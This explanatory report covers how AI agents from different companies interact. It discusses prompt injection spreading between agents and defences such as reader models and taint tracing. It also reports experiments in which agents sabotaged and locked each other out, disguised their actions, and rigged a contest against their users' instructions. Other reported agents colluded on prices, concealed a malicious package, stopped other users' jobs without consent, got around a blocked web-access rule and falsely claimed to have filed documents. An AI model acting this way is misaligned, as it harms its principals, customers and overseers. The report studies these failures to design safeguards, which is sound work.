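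A definite rule worked better than general caution. In a second test, the models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models never broke the rule, including Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer in the first test. They only had to read the system's result, not judge whether the user was honest. Ministral 3B, a small model, changed the address in 36 per cent of the conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority. The harness could prevent this by blocking the change for unverified users.

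### Which claims are worth checking

Checking everything would be slow and expensive. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *L* the loss from relying on a false claim, and *c* the cost of a check that always catches one. The check is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose 4 per cent of sellers' stock claims are false, and each false claim costs the buyer $2,000. A $5 check that catches every false claim would save an average of $80 per claim checked (0.04 × $2,000), or $75 after its own cost. It would break even if 1 claim in 400 were false. A check that catches half the false claims would save $40 before its cost. Asking the seller's agent "Are you sure?" may save almost nothing, because the agent would probably consult the same stock list.

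An order usually depends on several claims. Suppose the seller says it has the servers, the freight company says it has a truck, and the haulier says it has a driver. If each claim independently has a 96 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.96³, or about 88 per cent, so roughly one order in nine would go wrong.

Claims are often less independent than they look. If the freight agent says the servers are ready because the seller's agent told it so, the buyer has two messages from one source. The buyer's agent should therefore ask other agents how they know something before counting their agreement as evidence.

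A check is also useless if its result cannot change the decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 simulated collaborations with stated costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. In 32 of them, a check before the work began was not worth its fee. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one anyway in 29 of these cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake in 8 of 42 cases, skipping a check that was worth buying. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 collaborations.

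Most of these models checked too much, whereas the agents in the A2-Failures runs hardly checked at all. One likely reason is that Chu and Huang listed the checks and their prices among the options, while an agent in an ordinary exchange has to think of checking by itself. A company can avoid relying on the model to do this by putting the calculation in the harness. The company then needs an estimate of *p*, which it can get by checking a random sample of each seller's claims.

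### How instructions spread between companies

Unlike a false claim, which misinforms an agent, a prompt injection makes it follow someone else's instruction. For example, an attacker could hide a request for private data in a product description. An agent that reads the page to compare prices might then send the data out.

The injection can spread if the hidden text also includes an instruction to repeat it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one agent's output becomes another's input. In the server order, the seller's agent could pick up an injection from a supplier's website and include it in a quote. The buyer's agent could then pass it to the freight company in a delivery request. Every message would travel over a legitimate connection between business partners. Reid and colleagues add that the chain would be hard to detect because each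 company would notice only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to one of its systems.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, identified 506 attempted prompt injections among 19,802 Moltbook posts from a 72-hour period, or about 2.6 per cent. One account wrote 60 of them, nearly all identical.

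The researchers counted attempts and did not measure how many agents obeyed. The count also does not show that agents decided to attack each other. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, explains in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this way. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined a larger sample of 228,684 posts over seventeen days and classed 18.28 per cent as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much broader than prompt injection, so the two percentages do not show that attacks increased.

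### Keeping messages from becoming commands

The basic defence is to treat a counterparty's message as data, which the agent may use but should not obey. Writing this into the agent's instructions is not enough. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four of six agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests but still fell for at least one attack that made them act outside their role.

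Agents cannot ignore outside text either. *APEX* (2026) points out that many tasks depend on untrusted information. The buyer's agent, for example, cannot place an order without reading a quote. Legitimate messages also contain requests, such as "Please confirm the delivery address". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4 per cent of Moltbook posts contained language that prompts action. A filter that blocked all such language would therefore block much ordinary conversation.

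Filters that look for typical signs of an attack miss instructions that sound like normal business. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two such filters on 8,400 professional emails. The emails came in pairs that differed in one clause, which asserted authority in one version and was neutral in the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59.

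A stronger defence is to have one model read the message and another act on it. In the server order, a reader model could open the seller's message and fill in three fields: the quantity, the price and the arrival date. The harness would reject anything that was not a number or a date and pass the rest to the buying agent. The reader model might follow a hidden instruction, but it has no permission to pay or send messages, and the instruction would not fit into a number or date field. Reid and colleagues suggest the reader model could also paraphrase the text. This is more flexible but less safe, because the summary can still contain the injected instruction.

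This separation addresses what the security researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" (Fortune, 2026): an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Of these three, the reader has only the untrusted content. But a number field can hold a false stock figure, so the buyer still has to check the claim.

Software can also track where text came from with a technique called taint tracing. The software labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label when an agent copies or forwards the text. A summary gets the labels of every text it draws on. The labels let a harness apply a rule like AgentCap's, which accepts a payment's recipient only from a source the deployer trusts. If an attack succeeds, the labels help investigators find where it entered.

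*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that signing messages and tracking their origin reduced successful injections between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. The test used one system of six agents, and the benefit may be smaller between companies. If the seller's agent has already obeyed an injection, it will validly sign the message that passes the injection on. The buyer's software also cannot trace the text back to the supplier's website unless the seller's system passes on the origin labels.

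### Reputation

Models that remember past dealings with a partner can use its record to decide how much to check. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a proven partner 60 to 85 per cent less than they did without memory. After a failure, their trust returned more slowly than it had first formed. However, *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) found that memory changed which peers agents consulted but detected no improvement in the accuracy of their answers.

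A clean record is also weaker evidence of a seller's accuracy than it seems. If a seller has made *n* stock claims and none was false, the upper limit of its true error rate is about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, by a statistical rule of thumb. After 50 correct claims, the rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The $5 check is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.25 per cent, and the buyer would need about 1,200 correct claims, with none false, to be 95 per cent confident of that.

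This calculation assumes that the seller will keep behaving as before. A dishonest seller could fill 50 orders of $200 each and then cheat on an order for $20,000. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal. The seller would have a perfect score when the large order arrived. Even afterwards, a score based on the number of honest orders would be 98 per cent, although only a third of the money had gone to honest sales. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) warns that an attacker could similarly win models' trust and then feed them misleading information.

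The rule for checks gives some protection, because it depends on the possible loss as well as the seller's record. With $20,000 at stake, a $5 check is worthwhile even if only 1 claim in 3,000 is false. A company should therefore check a reputable seller less on small orders but keep checking large ones.

A seller with a ruined score can also return under a new name, or register many agents that recommend each other. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents. A reputation system therefore has to attach scores to verified companies and count recommendations from one company's agents as a single recommendation. This requires an institution that can establish which company is behind each agent.

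Without such an institution, a buyer can give every newcomer the lowest level of trust, so a new name brings no advantage. This would also hurt honest new sellers, but they could offer to accept payment after delivery. In the server order, the buyer could then inspect all twelve servers before paying.

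## Handling conflicting goals and shared resources

An order can fail even when every message is true and every agent follows its instructions. Suppose the hardware seller's warehouse has one loading dock with eight slots a day, and ten freight agents each need one slot tomorrow. Every freight company has told its agent to make sure its truck gets loaded, so each agent tries to book three slots in case the truck is late. The first three agents take all eight. The dock loads three trucks and stands idle for five slots, while the other seven trucks leave empty.

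Booking spare slots made sense for each agent because the harm fell on the others. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. Limits on each agent's permissions would not have prevented it, since all ten agents had permission to book. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not work either. A freight company whose agent booked one slot would lose out to companies whose agents booked three.

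The companies can prevent much of this by settling five things before the agents start:

1. Find the shared resource. This is anything that one agent can use up, block or change for another, such as dock slots, a budget, a calendar or a file.
2. Decide who has priority when there is not enough for everyone. The warehouse might load the trucks with the earliest delivery deadlines first.
3. Set limits that software enforces, such as one slot per truck.
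4. Name who can stop the work. The warehouse manager might have the power to freeze all bookings.
5. Define when an agent must ask a person, for example before it cancels another company's booking or undoes another agent's work.

A freight company can do the first and last of these alone. For the rest, it needs the cooperation of whoever controls the dock.

### Three agents told to rewrite one program

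In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on incompatible instructions, based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same Claude model had access to a computer that ran a Python program. Each was told to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours at a time and ran 120 episodes per model.

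The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up or when the agents reached a truce, and some were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unsettled.

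The 98 per cent figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. In several others, the agents held a contest over whose version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The contest ended the fight, but none of the users had agreed to it.

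The agents could not have worked out the right language, because that choice belonged to the people who instructed them. In many of the successful truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene. A deployer can require this earlier by telling an agent to stop and ask a person as soon as it finds another agent changing the same program. The computer could also give the first agent a lock on the program, so that the second receives an error naming the first agent and its principal. This would reveal the conflict before any sabotage, but a person would still have to choose the language.

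### Agents that all make the same choice

In a second experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

These agents also came from one developer, and agents with the same model and similar information tend to act alike. For example, when 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, partly because they will not all run Claude.

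Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, give some reason to think that variety would help. Nine agents each had one job left and had to choose between two simulated servers without seeing each other's choices. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of completed jobs was

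min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

Researchers tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in groups of nine agents, with every agent in a group running the same model. The agents sent jobs to two servers, A and the smaller B, and all of them read the same true record that A had just recovered from a failure. Seven agents using A and two using B would complete eight jobs, but nine using A would complete only six. Four of the models sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed 4.9.

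The researchers then gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for. The average rose to 7.25 jobs for both Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Gemini gained little and Sol did worse than with no number at all. The benefit therefore came from giving the agents different numbers. Two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, almost always chose A regardless.

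Groups of agents from different developers might spread their requests in a similar way, but this study did not test any. Four of the five models preferred the same server, so mixed groups may still crowd the same resource. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that mixing agents with people lowered the group's total cost in a simulated choice of roads, although the agents did worse than the people when agents made up most of the group.

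Variety can also cause failures, as in the ambulance experiment, where two models had learned opposite driving rules. Assigning the work directly is safer. When Ezaki and colleagues used the private numbers to tell every agent which server to choose, Sol and Haiku followed the instructions exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that directed only some of the agents lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the remaining agents also chose server B.

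### Prices that rise together

Anthropic's third experiment was a market in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without communicating, does not require a language model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36 per cent after the stations adopted pricing software. They also point out that collusion, unlike most failures, usually benefits the agents' principals. Customers pay the higher prices, so a seller has little reason to check whether its agent is colluding.

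Collusion is failure C4 in the A2-Failures catalogue. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied it in a simulated car market, where buyers' agents colluded only when the researchers prompted them to. When prompted, some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. One agent running Claude Opus declined to hold back its offers and called the plan "bid rigging and market allocation". Claude agents refused to collude as buyers in this study but colluded as sellers in Anthropic's market. The two settings differed in several ways. In the car market, for example, another buyer openly proposed the scheme. A company should not assume that an agent that rejects an open proposal to collude will also set competitive prices.

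Evidence on mixed markets is also divided. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents, such as how much they valued future profits, generally weakened tacit collusion. But a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model held the price high and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found the same pattern among sellers using models from different developers, even though nobody had told the agents which should lead. Customers therefore cannot rely on variety among developers to keep prices competitive.

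Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in a simulated market with two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor lowered them further. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, however, a simple instruction not to collude pushed prices almost down to cost. But sellers write these instructions and may profit by leaving them out. Penalties and new competitors are more dependable because a marketplace can introduce them without the sellers' consent.

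### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Users could avoid many conflicts over a shared resource by giving all their requests to a single agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, and the agents in each team could message each other.

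| Setting | Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for running jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | One or two machines that test code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

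In the fourth setting, users shared a food order or a booking, and one of them had a special request. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the team did.

In the research setting, teams failed partly because fewer agents took part as the team grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. Agents running the OpenAI and Alibaba models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a company that looked only at the total score would favour agents that override other people's work.

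In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before paying in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The agent met the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the block. Letting only one lead agent pay made almost no difference.

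A clear priority rule helped more consistently than a lead. In the hardest software release, the Opus 5 team achieved 65 per cent of the best possible value. Adding a lead without guidance reduced this to 38 per cent, while telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised it to 97 per cent without a lead. The researchers ran the priority test only five times per scenario, but clearer instructions also helped in the clinic. Agents had often given an urgent patient a later date to avoid moving a routine appointment. New instructions prohibited this and told agents to act on what they heard and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's result.

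Leads improved every team in the research setting, but their instructions already included a priority rule to spend the budget where it did the most good.

Some groups cannot use a coordinator, because it has to know all the requests and control the whole resource. In the server order, the buyer and the seller would not tell a coordinator their price limits. They could still share a priority rule for the dock without revealing those limits.

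### Problems that each agent leaves to the others

People are less likely to act on a problem when others could also act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the team wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

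These goals were incompatible. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers compared the team's choice with a single agent's.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is or from tests of a single agent.

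In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. In the news task, they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished product and allowed to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Naming a lead without the specification raised it by about 26 points, but the gain varied more across models. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

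### Who could name a lead

The manager in these experiments could name a safety lead because it commanded the team, but the companies in the server order have no such manager. Each might assume that another has checked the dock's opening hours. Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that a shared workspace has a lead. In their research setting, even a lead that could only give advice improved the results, but the users had told their agents to follow its decisions, an instruction that a competitor has no reason to give its agent.

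The owner of a shared resource is often the best candidate to settle conflicts over it, because it can enforce a decision by refusing service. A warehouse can turn away a truck without a booking, and open-source maintainers can reject a code change. But the owner may favour itself, for example by loading its own trucks first. The companies involved can limit this by writing the priority rule into their contract, so that the owner only applies it.

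If the companies trade through a marketplace, the marketplace could appoint a lead that has no stake in the order and suspend agents that ignore the lead. On the open internet, nobody can appoint a lead for everyone, but a company can make one of its own agents responsible for checking the whole delivery and let it withhold the company's payment when something is wrong.

### A warning that did not stop a release

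Giving an agent responsibility achieves little without such a power. In failure C3 of the A2-Failures catalogue, an agent follows a private instruction despite evidence against it. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a software release in which one agent was responsible for security and another for publishing. The security agent had a warning about a malicious package and asked whether the release contained it. The release agent had the full list of packages but refused to share it. The security agent therefore filed a decision to block the release, while the release agent filed one to ship it, mentioning only a legitimate update to a different package.

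The release agent concealed the problem because the researchers had told it to. Even so, better detection would not have been enough. The security agent asked the right question and correctly decided to block the release, but its decision was only a message and could not itself stop the release. The run still scored 0.88 out of 1.

The system that publishes the software could instead give the security agent a binding veto by refusing any release that lacks its signed approval. The release agent would then gain nothing by hiding the list of packages, because it could not get approval without sharing it.

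A veto can only stop an action. In another run, an analyst's agent noticed during a cyberattack that the lead agent had isolated the wrong computer, and it objected, but the lead refused to change the target. Blocking the lead's action would still have left the computer that should have been isolated connected, so the analyst's agent needed a way to bring in a person who could order the correct step.

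Stopping can also be the wrong outcome. In a dispute over a $428 purchase, a marketplace's agent received conflicting tracking numbers from the buyer and the seller. It withheld both the seller's payment and the refund the buyer should have received. A pause therefore needs a deadline by which a person decides what happens next.

### Comparing the remedies

The best remedy depends on how the agents interfere with each other.

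| Remedy | Example at the loading dock | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Each truck can have one slot | Agents take more than they need | Slots may go unused if a truck does not come |
| Lock | Only one agent at a time can change a delivery | Agents undo each other's work | An agent that crashes can leave the lock closed |
| Binding veto | No truck leaves until a safety inspector approves its load | An agent ignores a warning | One cautious or hostile party can hold up everyone |
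| Pause triggered by total use | Bookings stop when requests exceed a set number per minute | Many agents act at once | It also stops agents that caused no problem |
| Auction | Companies bid for the last slot | Agents exaggerate how urgent their delivery is | Bidders can collude, and richer companies have an advantage |

Quotas and locks are the easiest measures to start with, because ordinary software can enforce them without information about anyone's motives. A quota should apply to each verified company or truck rather than each agent. A lock should expire unless its holder renews it. The warehouse could also release a dock slot when a truck is 20 minutes late, which would reduce the waste from a strict quota.

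A pause based on total use can respond to a surge even when every agent stays within its own limit. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing requests first and stopping them only if the surge continues. They also advise keeping the exact threshold secret so that agents cannot stay just below it. For markets, they suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. This would help if thousands of shopping agents reacted to the same small price cut by switching sellers at once.

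An auction can remove the reward for lying about urgency. Suppose the highest bidder wins the last slot but pays only the second-highest bid, and the slot is worth $300 to the buyer. The buyer's agent does best by bidding $300, because a higher bid would help it win only when the price is above $300, and a lower bid could lose it the slot when the price is below $300. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a sealed-bid auction neutralised deceptive agents because it always awarded the item to the highest authorised bid, whatever the agents said in their messages.

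The same auction is vulnerable to collusion. If the only other bidder values the slot at $280, the buyer should pay $280. But if that bidder agrees with the buyer to bid $10, the buyer pays $10 and the warehouse loses $270. The warehouse can set a minimum price and invite more bidders, but it cannot detect the agreement from a single auction.

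## Testing agents together before relying on them

The buyer, the seller and the freight company can each test their own agent before the server order, and all three agents can pass. The order may still fail, because many failures depend on how the agents interact. In the ambulance experiment, for example, each model followed the driving rules it had learned, but the two models together blocked the road.

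Knowing exactly how each agent behaves may not be enough to predict how a group will perform. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment with two simulated servers, the agents in a group received either the same number or different ones. Two of the models chose each server at nearly the same rate in both cases, but the groups completed very different numbers of jobs.

Suppose, for example, that agents choose the larger of two servers seven times out of nine. If every group splits seven to two, each group completes eight jobs. If seven groups in nine send all their jobs to the larger server and the other two send all theirs to the smaller one, the average falls to 5.1. Testing one agent at a time would show agents choosing the larger server 78 per cent of the time in both cases.

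In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models small mazes to solve. A model working alone received two copies of the maze, each with about half the squares hidden, but together the copies showed the whole maze. In a pair, each agent received one copy, and the two had to agree on every move. Nearly every model did worse with an identical partner than alone. In one failed run, the first agent gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row.

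In mixed pairs, the score also depended on which model wrote first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 opened the conversation, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's looser way of describing the maze. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a company should still test both orders.

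The obvious remedy is to test the whole server order with all three agents, but no company can do this alone. The buyer can send messages to the seller's agent, but it cannot copy that agent into a test environment, read its instructions or reset it for a second run. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap.

### Choosing a baseline

A buyer who knows that the agents complete 80 per cent of test orders correctly still needs to know how well the alternative would do. If people do the work now, the natural comparison is with their performance, including the cost of their time and mistakes.

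A single agent is a useful baseline where the companies share a goal, such as arranging the delivery. With invented data, one agent can hold every company's records, and testers can measure how much worse separate agents do on the same task. This baseline doesn't work for negotiating the price, because an agent that knew both sides' limits would have nothing to negotiate.

Paliskara and colleagues also tested teams whose agents could not message each other. In the clinic, silent teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, which could still read the shared calendar and patient notes, succeeded in 81.0 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams that could send messages. In the research setting, silent teams achieved only 7 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 30 per cent with messages. A company can run the same comparison to find out whether messaging helps its own agents.

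Adding agents may not help. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that automatically design a team of agents for a task with a single model that answered five times and kept the most common answer. The single model generally matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where teams running GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

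The researchers then wrote problems suited to teamwork. The solver had to use long tables of share prices to work out which of several investors could reach a profit or loss target first or last. The automatic teams still did worse than the single model. The researchers also designed a team by hand, with ordinary software directing each step. This team balanced accuracy and cost better than the single model, except when it ran GPT-4o.

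Each of these teams had one operator and a central coordinator, so the results apply to how a company divides its own work. Only the seller can reserve the stock, so the buyer cannot replace the seller's agent, but the buyer can test whether its own side of the order needs one agent or several.

### The AI Organizations study

A single agent can also be a baseline for judging a team's conduct. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team running the same model on twelve tasks. Ten tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In these, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The other two were the sepsis and news software tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues later reused. The researchers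 ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consulting proposals, "ethics" meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

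The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed their part without considering ethics. When an agent did raise a concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

The gap also depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. The researchers found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose ethics scores were low even when it worked alone, or with GPT-5 mini, which often failed to send emails in the right format.

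The study shows that acceptable agents can form a worse team, but because the agents in each team shared a developer, a model and a goal, it cannot show how large the effect would be between companies. The effect might be larger, because a seller's agent has more reason to drop a partner that objects, or smaller, because different models may object more often. In the mazes, Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 40 per cent lower between identical models than between different ones. Since the effect could go either way, a company has to test the mixture of agents it plans to use.

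### Simulated counterparties and joint tests

The buyer can begin by building simulated seller agents. Reid and colleagues suggest testing an agent against a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of the agent itself. Copies are convenient but may hide misunderstandings, because two copies of the buyer's agent will probably read "delivery date" the same way, while the real seller's agent may not. The buyer should therefore use models from several developers and give them different instructions. One simulated seller might be honest but slow, another might have an outdated stock list, and a third might try to learn the buyer's budget.

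The tests should also include breakdowns, such as late replies, malformed messages, contradictory tool results and an agent that goes offline. Some task instructions should not identify which agent holds a missing fact. Otherwise, as Shekkizhar and colleagues point out, the test does not measure whether an agent can find the right counterparty.

A joint test is more realistic. The companies connect their real agents in a shared environment, with invented orders and no real money. Reid and colleagues propose that a group of companies under common rules could require every member to take part in such tests. A seller could also offer a test version of its agent at a separate address, just as payment companies let customers practise with fake cards.

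| | Simulated counterparties | Seller's test address | Joint test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Depends on the buyer's guesses about the seller's agent | The seller's own agent, if the seller keeps the test version up to date | Real agents from all the companies |
| Cost | The buyer pays for every model but can test at any time | Low for the buyer, but the seller has to maintain a second system | High, because the companies must agree on scenarios, dates and an operator |
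| Secrecy | The other companies learn nothing | The seller can study how the buyer's agent bargains | Participants can study each other's agents |
| Who sees the results | The buyer | Each company sees its own side | Whoever the companies' agreement names |

Testing with invented price limits keeps the real figures secret, but it can still reveal how an agent negotiates. If the buyer's agent always gives in after a third refusal, the seller can learn this in a test and use it later. An independent operator could reduce this risk by running the agents, withholding the transcripts and giving each company only its own agent's scores. But the operator would still have to share some findings, because the companies need to know about failures that involve them all, such as their agents using "price" to mean different things.

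A successful joint test, like a seller's clean record, cannot prove that a counterparty will behave well later. Joint tests are therefore best for finding incompatibilities between honest parties. To prepare for dishonest sellers, the buyer needs to test its agent against simulated sellers that try to cheat.

### Scoring each agent for its own principal

An overall score shows whether the agents finished the task, but it can leave out how they did so and whom they harmed. In the A2-Failures dispute over service credits, the client's and vendor's agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. The checks tested, for example, whether the amount was high enough for the client and within the vendor's authority, but none of them covered confidentiality.

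A separate judge scored the agents' messages and gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had revealed the vendor's confidential findings. Higher scores seem to mean worse disclosure, since the agent that revealed that its lowest price was $350,000 in the lease negotiation received a 9. That lease had also passed every outcome check.

A valid agreement can also be a poor one. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements (about 42 per cent) could have been changed to help at least one side without hurting the other. For example, the buyer might be willing to accept delivery a day early, when the freight company has a half-empty truck and could charge less. If no agent asks about earlier delivery, the companies may sign a valid contract for the more expensive day.

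Across 180 negotiation runs, teams of four agents scored lower than teams of two, whichever of the two models acted for the buyer. Shekkizhar and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive, so it does not show that the extra agents caused the lower scores. The messages contained frequent false claims that an agent had filed a document, as well as leaks of private price limits.

Agents could also score well without working together. One lead agent contacted neither of its two specialists and still scored 0.87 for its review of an employee handbook. In another scenario, the researchers had blocked web access for the whole team, but one agent got around this by asking its model provider's service to search the web, and the team received full marks. To measure cooperation, a test needs to include some criteria that the lead agent cannot meet from its own files, and to check how the agents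 reached the answer as well as the answer itself.

The companies in the server order could use a separate scorecard for each agent.

| Agent | Result for its principal | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | Twelve working servers arrive on time for no more than $20,000, including delivery | Keeps the spending limit private and checks the stock before paying |
| Seller's agent | The price is at or above the seller's minimum | Keeps the minimum private and promises only servers that exist |
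| Freight agent | The fee covers the cost and a truck is free | Keeps other customers' deliveries private |

Each company has to write its own row, because only the seller knows its lowest price. The companies should not average the rows. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* similarly recommends reporting costs separately for people and agents, because a better group average can hide a loss for those who delegated to an agent.

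Software can check some items exactly, for example by searching the messages for the spending limit. Others need a judge, and if the judge is a language model, it can make the same mistakes as the agents it grades. Shen and colleagues compared their automatic ethics grader with human ratings of 74 proposals and found a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. That is enough to support a large difference between averages, but not to clear an individual agent. People should read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge passed.

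### How many runs, and when to test again

Models do not give the same answer every time, so one successful order is weak evidence. If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs show no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of runs fail, ten runs would all succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The buyer would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Davidson and colleagues ran each mixed pair at least 50 times, and Srinivasan and colleagues ran most of their set-ups about 30 times.

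Srinivasan and colleagues also reported the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of runs fall below. This matters more than the average when a buyer cannot cancel a purchase. They also ran the single agent with two extra sentences that made it responsible for safety, to check whether a change to the team did more than remind the agents to be careful.

The number of runs grows quickly. With three possible sellers, two freight companies and two choices of who writes first, 59 runs of each combination come to 708 for a single scenario. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running their 74 published scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion word fragments, the units providers usually charge by. Some of those teams had dozens of agents, so a three-agent order would cost far less per run. A company can also save money by doing only a few runs to check for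 cheap, reversible mistakes and many to check for expensive ones.

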